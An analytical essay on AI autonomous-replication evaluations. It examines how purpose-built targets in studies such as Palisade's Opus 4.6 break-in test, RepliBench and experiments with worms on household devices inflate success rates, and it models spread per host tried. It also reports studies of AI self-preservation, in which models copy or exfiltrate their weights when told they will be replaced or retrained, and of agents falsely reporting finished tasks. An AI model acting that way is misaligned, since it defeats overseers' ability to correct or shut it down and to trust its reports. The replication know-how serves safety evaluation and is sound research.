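# How realistic test environments must be for autonomous replication evaluations

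## Autonomous replication and the tests for it

Autonomous replication happens when an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Researchers test for this ability because a system that had it would be hard to switch off, since somebody would have to find and disable every copy. Most tests run on small networks that the researchers build themselves, with security flaws left in for the agent to find.

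*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. Researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told the model to break into a server and install a working AI model there. It succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, or 81%, leaving aside four runs in which it refused. The researchers had built the server for the experiment, with one easy flaw and no defences, and the prompt gave its address. The 81% is therefore not the chance that Opus 4.6 could spread across the internet if it tried, and how well it indicates that chance depends on how closely the test resembles the places where replication would have to happen.

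### Terms from AI and from computer security

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act on a computer. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The trained model itself is a large file of numbers called the weights, and a full copy of an agent needs both the weights and the harness. The weights that Opus 4.6 copied take up about 119 gigabytes and run only on a machine with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which few servers on the internet have.

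A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something a system's owner did not intend, and exploiting it means using it to do so. A CVE is a publicly catalogued software flaw with its own identifier, so that everyone who has to repair it knows which flaw is meant. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next. Traditional worms carry attack methods written in advance, whereas an agent could in principle work out a new method for each machine it reaches. This is a large part of why people worry about combining worms with agents.

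A planted vulnerability is a flaw that researchers put into a test target on purpose, so they know before the agent starts that a way in exists. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security puzzle with a known solution, and the solver proves success by finding a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which people practise attacks and defences.

### The stages of replication

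An agent that spreads by breaking into other people's machines has to find a target, gain access to it, move its own weights there, run them, keep the copy going, and then repeat the process from the new machine.

A target machine must be reachable over the network, have a flaw the agent can exploit, and have suitable GPUs and enough free disk space. Air and colleagues think finding such a machine is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test it.

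The researchers did test access, which they divided into four milestones: the agent finds the web application on the server, obtains a username and password, logs in, and gains full administrative control. The server made this easier than usual because the application stored login details for the machine it ran on. The researchers acknowledge that real web applications rarely do that. An attacker would normally need further steps to get from the application to the operating system.

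How hard it is for an agent to copy its own weights depends on the model. An agent built on an open-weight model may already have its weights to hand, or can download them from a public site. A commercial model like Opus 4.6 runs on its developer's computers, and users have no access to the weights. To replicate in the strict sense, it would first have to steal them. The Palisade researchers avoided this problem by placing the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the starting machine for Opus 4.6 to copy. The 81% figure therefore measures Opus 4.6's ability to replicate a different model. Smaller open models in the same study did copy their own weights, at lower rates.

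Next the agent has to install the software that runs the model, start it, and check that it responds. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success at this point, when the copy answered requests. The next question is persistence, meaning whether the copy stays up once the machine's owner notices a strange process, a large electricity bill or a slow server. Air and colleagues point out that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. That comparison is of limited use, though, because a transfer of over a hundred gigabytes followed by heavy GPU use is much more visible than many intrusions.

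Repetition is what separates replication from a single break-in. The new copy must itself be able to find and attack the next machine.

One way to see what a test measures is to write the chance of producing one copy as a product:

P(copy) = P(find a target) × P(gain access, given a target) × P(move the weights, given access) × P(run them, given the weights)

In the Palisade experiment, the researchers set the first term to one by naming the server and raised the second by planting an easy flaw. The 81% is therefore a conditional success rate, the share of attempts that succeed given everything the test supplied. If, hypothetically, one search in a hundred turned up a machine as vulnerable as the test server, the same skill would yield less than one copy per hundred searches. Spread could still be possible, because an agent can search many times. How fast the copies multiplied would also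 depend on how long each one survived.

An agent with money could rent a machine instead of breaking into one. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, reflects this. Its designers worked backwards from successful replication to four necessary capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources such as money or computing power, and persisting. One task asks the agent to sign up for an account with a simulated cloud provider, and another asks it to get past a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use. The designers test each part separately rather than the whole chain in one run.

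The table sets these designs beside CTFs and cyber ranges. The entries for those two describe the usual format, and individual exercises differ.

| Stage | Air and colleagues | AI Security Institute's RepliBench | Typical CTF | Typical cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | No; the prompt names the server | No search for vulnerable machines | No; the organisers supply it | Only inside the simulated network |
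| Gaining access | Yes, through a planted vulnerability | Mainly by acquiring computing power from simulated services | Yes, usually one puzzle at a time | Yes, often through several machines |
| Moving the weights | Yes | Yes, as a separate task | No | Not usually |
| Running them | Yes | Yes, as a separate task | No | Not usually |
| Persisting | No | Yes, as separate tasks | No | Sometimes |
| Repeating | Yes, in separate runs with open models | Yes, as a separate task | No | Further break-ins, but no copies |

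No column covers the search for suitable machines on the open internet, partly for ethical reasons, since a full test would mean attacking strangers' computers.

### Who starts the copying

Writers on replication worry about two different dangers. In the first, people release a replicating agent on purpose. Air and colleagues name criminals and state-aligned groups as likely users, with motives ranging from espionage to evading sanctions. The operator chooses the model, supplies the weights and the first machine, and writes the instructions. An open model is enough, and the models that completed the Palisade test ran on hardware that rents for a few dollars an hour.

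In the other case, an agent replicates on its own initiative. The standard name for this danger, rogue replication, comes from *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) by the nonprofit evaluator METR. Air and colleagues summarise it as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such an agent faces obstacles that an operator's agent does not. If it runs on a commercial model, it must get the model's weights out of the developer's systems or find a substitute for them, and the most capable models may need specialised hardware. It must also behave as though it wants to replicate.

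This last condition concerns propensity, or whether a system tries to replicate. Capability is whether it succeeds if it tries. The Palisade experiment measures capability, so its percentages exclude refusals. Excluding them makes a large difference for some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the remaining 36, so its success rate is 33% if refusals are excluded and 15% if they are counted.

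Which number is more useful depends on the danger being considered. Someone deliberately releasing a replicating agent would look for a model that complies, and anyone who has an open model's weights can train away its refusals, so the higher figure is more relevant to that case. Neither figure helps much in judging whether an agent would replicate on its own initiative, because the researchers told the model to replicate in every run, and its willingness to follow that instruction is poor evidence of what it would do without it.

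Evidence on propensity must come from other experiments, and Air and colleagues collect several. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models attempted to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In each experiment, the researchers built a situation that gave the model a reason and an opportunity to copy itself.

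Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous replication attempts in its own evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is mildly reassuring about the models of that period, but less so about agents that run for weeks on open-ended goals. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

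### What decisions rest on the tests

AI companies once planned to use replication tests to trigger stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer plan to, and the companies' own documents largely support this.

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. A model that reached it would have required a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation, but no automatic change in safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and later concluded that replication ability at the levels it had first considered did not require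 ASL-3.

Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, as current (Anthropic, 2026). Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Replication appears only in the changelog. The closest remaining category is misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes as its first threat model for autonomy. An agent spreading through other people's servers fits this category awkwardly, because the policy describes the danger as sabotage by systems with extensive access, especially inside AI companies.

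OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes Tracked Categories, which can hold up a release, from Research Categories, which the company studies further. The 2025 revision split an older tracked category, Model Autonomy, into three and put autonomous replication and adaptation among the Research Categories because OpenAI considered its threat model not yet mature. To meet OpenAI's definition of this capability, a model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and break the law on a scale that causes severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition applies whether someone instructed the model or it acted on its own initiative.

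The definition also excludes any replication that relies on abilities in a Tracked Category, such as cybersecurity. A model that spread by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended machines would meet the "High" cybersecurity threshold, and OpenAI would then require safeguards before releasing it. So replication is no longer a release criterion in its own right, but a model's ability to break into machines can still block its release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the still higher "Critical" threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra and announced a rewrite of the framework. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*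 called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union, sets out three tiers of loss-of-control risk. It does not mention replication by name, but its examples for the top tier include a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement.

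The AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses replication tests to gather evidence for safety cases based on inability, which argue that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. A model that fails some of the tasks needed for replication probably cannot replicate. The institute explicitly declines to infer that a model that passes every task could replicate in the real world, and it lists end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work. OpenAI similarly says that some of its own evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but that a pass does not prove it has.

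I think this asymmetry explains much of why realism has become pressing. While models failed even easy tests, an artificial network was good enough, because an agent that could not break into a server with a planted flaw was unlikely to do better against a defended one. Opus 4.6 succeeds 81% of the time, so that argument no longer applies to it. OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category are useful in deciding what should replace it. The harm must be plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI takes measurability to require evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". For replication, that would mean showing how scores on prepared servers relate to what agents can do on machines that no researcher has prepared.

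## What a test environment must share with the world

AI researchers have borrowed terms from psychology to describe how far test results hold in other settings. Ecological validity is how well the test conditions represent the conditions in which the result will be applied. External validity is whether an effect found in one setting also appears in others. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts an outcome measured outside the test. People often use the terms interchangeably, but a replication test can do well on one and badly on another.

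### Kinds of validity

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" in the 1940s for something narrower than its modern meaning. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, explain that he meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the distant object it indicates. The modern meaning is closer to what Brunswik called representative design. Psychologists already tried to choose people who represented a target population, and Brunswik wanted them to choose tasks and situations in the same way, as a sample from a "target ecology", the conditions they hoped to draw conclusions about. They would have to describe those conditions first and then show how the experiment represented them.

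For autonomous replication, the target ecology depends on the danger. If a criminal group releases an agent on the internet, the target ecology is every machine the agent might try, and most of those have no suitable GPU. If a model tries to escape its developer's control, the first machines it encounters belong to the developer. Many of those have the right hardware, and professional security staff watch them, so a single test network cannot represent both settings well.

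Holleman and colleagues complain that researchers call experiments ecologically valid or invalid without defining the term or giving criteria. They compare this with a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch. Wesley Mills objected that nobody could expect a cat in a small enclosure to act naturally, and Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues also find the phrase "the real world" too vague to specify where a result should apply, and would rather researchers named the context. In their own field, the study of how people attend to one another, they suggest describing attention while baking a cake separately from attention in a waiting room.

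An objection to a replication test is more useful to the test's designers if it is about a specific difference between the test environment and the real world. If the objection is that the test server had no monitoring and most servers of that kind do, the designers can check the claim and change the server. They can't do either if the objection is just that the test happened "only in a lab."

The standard account of external validity comes from Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), originally part of a handbook on educational research. They distinguished internal validity, which is whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself, from external validity, which concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalises. They thought no experiment could completely settle the question of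 external validity, and they warned that features which strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other. Planting a vulnerability in a test machine has this effect. Because the researchers know that a way in exists, they can attribute a failed run to the agent, whereas failure on an unprepared machine might only mean that there was nothing to find. But planting the flaw also makes the machine less like the ones an agent would meet elsewhere.

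Even a modest change of setting can move a score. Air and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B against a series of servers with different planted flaws. Excluding refusals, it produced a working copy in 19% of runs in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Someone who saw only these percentages would probably have guessed that the later servers were harder to break into, but the agent gained full control of the server in 64%, 94% and 96% of runs, and the decline came from failures during copying. The later rounds also started from machines that an earlier agent had set up, so the different flaws may not explain the decline.

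Checking a test's predictive validity means comparing its scores with outcomes outside the test. Neuropsychologists, for instance, ask whether a patient's score on a clinical test forecasts trouble with cooking or shopping. To do the same for replication, researchers would need test scores for many agents and a record of what those agents did on unprepared machines, and such records are scarce. They would also have to decide whether the test should predict how agents rank or how often they succeed. If conditions outside the laboratory cut every agent's success rate to a thousandth of its score, the test would still rank the agents correctly but would overstate their success rates by a factor of a thousand.

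AI benchmarks in general have a poor record here. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the abstract ability it is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Designers took all their test items from readily available datasets in 12.3% of cases, and some of them in another 27.0%. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves, so it may not describe dangerous-capability tests well.

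Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it does not predict how the model would do with larger numbers. A flaw planted in a replication test is chosen in much the same way, to give the problem a manageable solution.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a check that needs no outside data. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree with each other, and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. This could help show whether replication tests measure one ability or several, but not whether their scores are too high, because tests that all provide a vulnerable server with GPUs would share the same error and still agree.

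*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats validity as a property of the claim based on a test. Solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it has human-level reasoning. The wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more support the claim needs. In Air and colleagues' study, the small open model Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. Claiming that it could sometimes do the same on another server with an easily exploited flaw and a GPU requires little further evidence, but claiming that it could spread across the internet requires much more.

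### Ruling out and ruling in

The AI Security Institute uses RepliBench for rule-out inference, which means concluding that an agent lacks a capability because it fails an easy test. The institute declines to make rule-in inferences, in which success in a test is taken to show that the capability would work in the world. When an agent succeeds with a named target and an easy flaw, nobody yet knows how much its success depended on that help. To find out, evaluators have to remove the help, which makes the test more realistic.

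An easy test can still show that something is possible. Air and colleagues conclude that autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical, and a single working copy would justify that conclusion, but not a claim about how often replication succeeds elsewhere. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on agents that simulate attacks to look for weaknesses, and concludes that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world capability. It also points out that a pass-or-fail score cannot distinguish a more capable agent from one that merely suits the test better.

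The main objection to rule-out inference is that the model may have failed because its harness was weak, and somebody else could succeed with the same model in a better one. Some evidence supports this. In the first round with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the agent gained full control of the server in 30 runs but started the copying stage in only 15. Air and colleagues attribute the failures after that point mainly to technical problems, such as transfers that timed out, and not to limits of capability. The AI Security Institute saw models report that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, and end runs early despite instructions not to. All of these count as inability in the score. The harness matters most for small models. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that earlier tests wrongly dismissed small models because the models lacked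 information that a harness can supply.

The usual remedy is elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends roughly as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that nobody knows how much effort is enough. Developers do not always compare their elicitation with what attackers would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 50% on this point because its framework lists elicitation methods without showing that they match those of real attackers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests treating every result as a lower bound on capability and leaving a safety margin above it.

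A weak harness does not explain every failure, however. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copies in 25 runs. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same number of parameters, produced working copies in 4 of 31 runs in the same harness. So a model of that size could succeed in this harness, and much of the difference was probably due to the models.

A less discussed weakness of rule-out inference is that an easy test may not be easier than the real world in every respect. An agent fails on a server with one planted flaw if it misses that flaw, whereas a real company's network might contain dozens of weaknesses, any of which would let it in. A rule-out claim therefore depends on evaluators having thought of every route, and the AI Security Institute allows for this by qualifying its own claim with the words "under the model we are considering".

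The other weakness is that there were too few runs to rule out a low success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in the 85 runs where it did not refuse, but if the runs were independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence). That is low for a single attempt but may be enough for an agent that can keep trying new machines.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. That seems right if ruling out a capability means showing that a model could never perform the task. Tests can still show that a particular model, after a stated amount of elicitation, succeeds less than a stated percentage of the time on a task at least as easy as the real one. This narrower conclusion is useful for decisions about release, but it is valid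 only until somebody builds a better harness.

### Spread per host tried

A host is any computer on a network. For each host an agent tries, the earlier formula for the chance of one copy becomes a product of five conditional probabilities:

P(new copy) = P(reachable) × P(usable flaw, if reachable) × P(can run the model, if reachable and flawed) × P(attempt succeeds, given all of that) × P(nobody stops it, if it would otherwise succeed)

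Air and colleagues' results for Qwen3.6-27B illustrate such a chain. The agent gained full control of the server in 28 of 48 runs. It started copying in 27 of those 28 and moved the weights in all 27. It got the copy running in 16 of the 27. Multiplying the rates for each stage (28/48 × 27/28 × 16/27) gives an overall success rate of 16/48, or 33%.

All these steps belong to the fourth factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds on a suitable host. The other four factors equal 1 because the test used a prepared server. The product is therefore 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 × 1 = 0.33, the same as the laboratory score, which makes that score look like a rate of spread.

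Now suppose that one host in 1,000 is reachable, has a flaw the model can use and can run the model. The figure is invented. Suppose too that the model still succeeds a third of the time on those hosts and that nobody ever stops it. Then

P(new copy) = 1/1,000 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/3,000

and the agent has to try about 3,000 hosts, on average, for each new copy. Luck matters a good deal. If the tries are independent, an agent has a 37% chance of getting nothing from its first 3,000 hosts, and it needs about 9,000 to be 95% sure of at least one copy.

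Whether 3,000 hosts is a lot depends on how long each try takes. At one second per host, the agent would need 50 minutes, but at one minute per host it would need 50 hours, and somebody may have noticed by then. Calculating the reproduction number (the average number of new copies that one copy produces before it is removed) also requires knowing how long copies survive.

The example also shows which uncertainties are worth reducing. If the success rate on suitable hosts rose from 33% to the maximum of 100%, the agent would need 1,000 hosts per copy instead of 3,000. If the success rate stayed at 33% but suitable hosts made up one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, it would need 300,000. Estimates of the first three factors could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, since the laboratory test gives no information about them.

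The agent's skill still matters because it also affects the second factor. A more capable model can use more kinds of flaw, so more hosts are suitable for it. A test with one easy flaw cannot detect this difference. Two models might both score 90% on it even if one could use ten times as many of the flaws found elsewhere.

Multiplying the share of reachable hosts that have a usable flaw by the share that have a suitable GPU can be misleading, because what matters is how common flaws are among machines that can run the model. Suppose each share is one in 100. If the two are unrelated, one host in 10,000 has both. If GPU servers are ten times as likely as other hosts to have such a flaw, perhaps because research groups set them up in a hurry, the figure is about one in 1,000. If their owners guard them with unusual care, it could be far lower than one in 10,000.

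### Dimensions of realism

Test designers can change each factor through features of the environment. The table lists the main features and their settings in the test that produced the 33% figure.

| Dimension | What can vary | Factors it mainly affects | Setting in the 33% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How targets are found | The agent receives an address, or has to search | Reachable | The prompt named the server |
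| Density of flaws | How many machines have a usable flaw, and how hard it is to use | Usable flaw; attempt succeeds | One server with one easy flaw |
| Defences | Firewalls, monitoring, staff who respond | Attempt succeeds; nobody stops it | None |
| Network layout | What lies between the agent and the target | Reachable | Both on one small, isolated network |
| Hardware | Graphics memory and disk space | Can run the model | Supplied |
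| Time | How long the agent has, and how long its copy must last | Attempt succeeds; nobody stops it | Success counted once the copy responded |
| Noise | Irrelevant machines, false leads, ordinary traffic | Attempt succeeds; nobody stops it | No other machines or users |

Irrelevant machines and false leads waste an agent's time, but ordinary traffic may hide its activity from defenders. A test network with little of this noise could therefore make replication look easier or harder than it would be on a real network.

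An environment can look much more realistic without changing any of these factors. Air and colleagues repeated their experiment on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from each machine to the next, making three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This looks far more like spread across the internet than copying between two containers on one server does. But the researchers had planted a flaw in each of the three target machines, given them all GPUs and arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name. The run showed that replication did not depend on the container setup, but it did not show how many hosts an agent would have to try.

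A test environment can also look unrealistic and still share the properties that matter. Vision researchers often use Gabor patches, blurred striped discs that resemble little in everyday life. Holleman and colleagues explain that the patches' spatial properties match what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to well, and that experimenters can control them precisely. The equivalent for replication might be a network of 1,000 crude simulated machines, only one of which is suitable. It would not look like the internet, but it would test whether an agent can find that machine and how long it takes, which a perfect imitation of a single vulnerable company server would not.

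Appearance matters if it changes how the model behaves. The AI Security Institute found that models sometimes noticed they were in a simulated environment and then refused to complete the task. Otherwise, designers should focus on the factors that could change the result most, which depend on the target environment. On the open internet, these are probably how common security flaws are and what hardware the machines have. Inside an AI company, where suitable GPUs are common, defences are likely to matter more. Suppose that one machine in ten there is suitable, that the model succeeds on a third of those, and that security staff stop 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed. Each attempt would then have a one in 3,000 chance of success. But the company may not have 3,000 machines, and its staff would probably shut the agent down after catching it the first time, so treating each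 attempt as independent would overstate the danger.

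## Replication experiments on purpose-built targets

Since 2023, researchers have tested agents on more and more of the replication chain. The earliest tests covered separate steps. In later experiments, agents had to copy a model onto a machine they could already use, break into a server before copying, or spread through a network of dozens of machines. The researchers prepared the targets in all of these experiments, but they prepared them differently and counted different things as a copy, so similar success rates can reflect quite different abilities.

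### Separate tasks

METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) introduced the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. The researchers built four simple agents and tested them on 12 tasks that this ability would involve. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the others. METR did not think the tests could rule out replication by the next generation of models, and it expected that further training could make even existing models much more competent.

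RepliBench, from the AI Security Institute, covers similar material in more detail, with 86 tasks in 20 families. The institute ran seven leading models on it in 2025, and none could do every part. The models were consistently good at dealing with cloud providers but struggled to get a copy onto a new machine and keep it there.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute used the hardest version of each task. These are "pass@10" scores, which give the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds about 7% of the time can reach 50%. The measure is reasonable for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the chance of success for an agent that gets only one attempt.

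Scores on individual steps are also a poor predictor of whether an agent can complete the whole chain. An agent that manages each of five steps 80% of the time will complete all five in a row only 33% of the time, assuming that the steps are independent. In practice, agents also fail in the transitions between steps. A component test starts the agent in a tidy state with the previous step already done, whereas an agent working through the whole chain has to continue from whatever state it left behind. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B often failed between taking over the server and starting to copy, which a test that scored the break-in and the copying separately would have missed.

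The institute's reported rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 calls for the same caution. If the tests behind it resemble RepliBench, the 60% measures performance on parts of replication, not the whole process. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed Palisade's whole sequence in 2 of 36 runs, and Opus 4.5, released that November, did so in 6 of 37. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models could complete most of the steps separately well before they could complete them in sequence.

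### Copying onto machines that are already open

Pan and colleagues (2025) had agents carry out the whole copying process as a single task. Air and colleagues report that the open model Qwen2.5-32B, using a simple harness, succeeded in 70% of attempts. Pan and colleagues gave the agent direct access to the target, so it did not have to find or break into a machine. The 70% is therefore the success rate for moving a model to a computer that will accept it and starting it there.

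Whether this counts as replication depends on the threshold used. The LessWrong forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* critiques an earlier paper by the same group. According to the post, that paper's system copied its weights and harness and changed its approach after errors, but did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. The critic thought it more useful to ask what kinds of replication exist and which systems can do each than to ask whether models had passed a single threshold.

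*SOCK* (2025), which introduced another replication benchmark, reports that such experiments often did not require the copy to persist and under-represented ordinary constraints such as computing power, the money to pay for it, and the amount of text a model can process at once. A copy that answers one request and then runs out of any of these can pass the test but would not last outside the laboratory.

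The most recent experiment of this type, from Anthropic, has attracted the most public argument. In Palisade's test, only a machine with a powerful GPU could run the copy. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a replicating agent needs such machines. They concluded that within months small models might be good enough to spread across inexpensive household electronics, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes (small computers that plug into a television). Their evidence comes from separate experiments, each of which supplied something that the others tested.

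In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, including a small Jetson board, a Mac and a PC with a gaming graphics card. It succeeded on eight. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, identifies the agent as Qwen3.5-9B and the model it installed as Llama 3.1-8B. Installing such software on an unfamiliar machine often fails because a driver is missing or two packages conflict. Older malware has no general way to handle such problems, so this result supports part of the argument. It covers only one stage of replication, because the agent already had access to each machine.

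Some runs also let an agent leave notes for its successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported that the first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time, and later generations as much as 84% of the time. Most experiments start every run afresh, so their scores may understate what a line of copies could do.

In a different experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 TV boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to break into a system. The researchers set up the boxes by hand, so the experiment showed that the hardware could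 run the model, but not whether an agent could have installed it.

华尔街见闻 also describes a calculation that applies this result to Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. Divided into groups of 15, that many devices could hold about 133,000 copies of the model. However, the 15 boxes in the experiment were on one local network, and few households own 15 TV boxes. Copies split across homes would have to send every intermediate result over the internet, so the measured speed probably does not apply to them.

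A further test examined whether an AI worm could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. The researchers placed the worm on one machine and tasked it with finding the others, copying itself across and getting a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models managed many of the steps but could not complete the full sequence. With only five trials, the true rate of complete success could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%.

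Two features of the set-up matter more than the small sample. Every emulated device had an open port that required no login, so the worm could enter without exploiting a flaw or guessing a password. Zhou and Freeman say this makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also much too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. It installed Llama 3.1-8B on each machine rather than a copy of itself.

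Zhou and Freeman argue that a replicator on household devices would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off. The worm in their trials did have one, the separate server that ran GLM-5.2. Turning off that server would have left up to eight machines with a small model on each, and small models had just failed to complete the cycle. The experiment therefore tested the spread of a worm without the property that makes the prospect alarming.

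Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, attacked the study more broadly. He wrote that it showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and told them to spread to machines with no login. Nolan reports that Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still had not shown what was claimed in its headline. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

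Kurtzer is right about hacking, and about self-replication if the term requires a model to copy itself. His complaint about agency is weaker because the experiment tested capability, not propensity. None of his points applies to the hardware result.

The post concedes most of what the critics say about the set-up. It describes the open port and the separate server, and Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the post's admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The remaining disagreement is about how much a forecast can add to these results. Zhou and Freeman used the past rate of improvement in small models to estimate that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 in their test by the end of 2026. They call the estimate rough, and it assumes that the rate continues. Running the same eight-machine test on the newest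 small models would check the forecast directly, since the end of the year is only weeks away.

Even if the forecast is right, it concerns a score in a test where the targets' port was left open. A small model that earned that score would still have to get into devices whose owners or makers had closed the port, and it would have to fit on them. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become a million in about two months, but only if suitable devices remained plentiful and nobody removed any copies, and the trials measured neither condition.

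Saxton, who writes about AI security, tested at home whether a language model would fit on the cheap single-board computer that helps run his house. The board had 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as each TV box. A one-billion-parameter model wrote about 13 tokens per second and passed six of eight simple checks. It failed one because it issued a command for a garage light that was not on its list of devices. A four-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the board had only 3 to spare because it was already doing its normal job. The experiment took one evening and used six prompts, but it points to two conditions that purpose-built devices leave out. A hijacked gadget is usually busy, and its owner will notice if it stops working.

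### Breaking into one server

Air and colleagues supplied the hardware but required the agent to break in before copying anything. After the four milestones for gaining access, they tracked four more for copying. The agent had to find the weights on its own machine, get them onto the target, start the software that serves the model, and get an answer from the copy.

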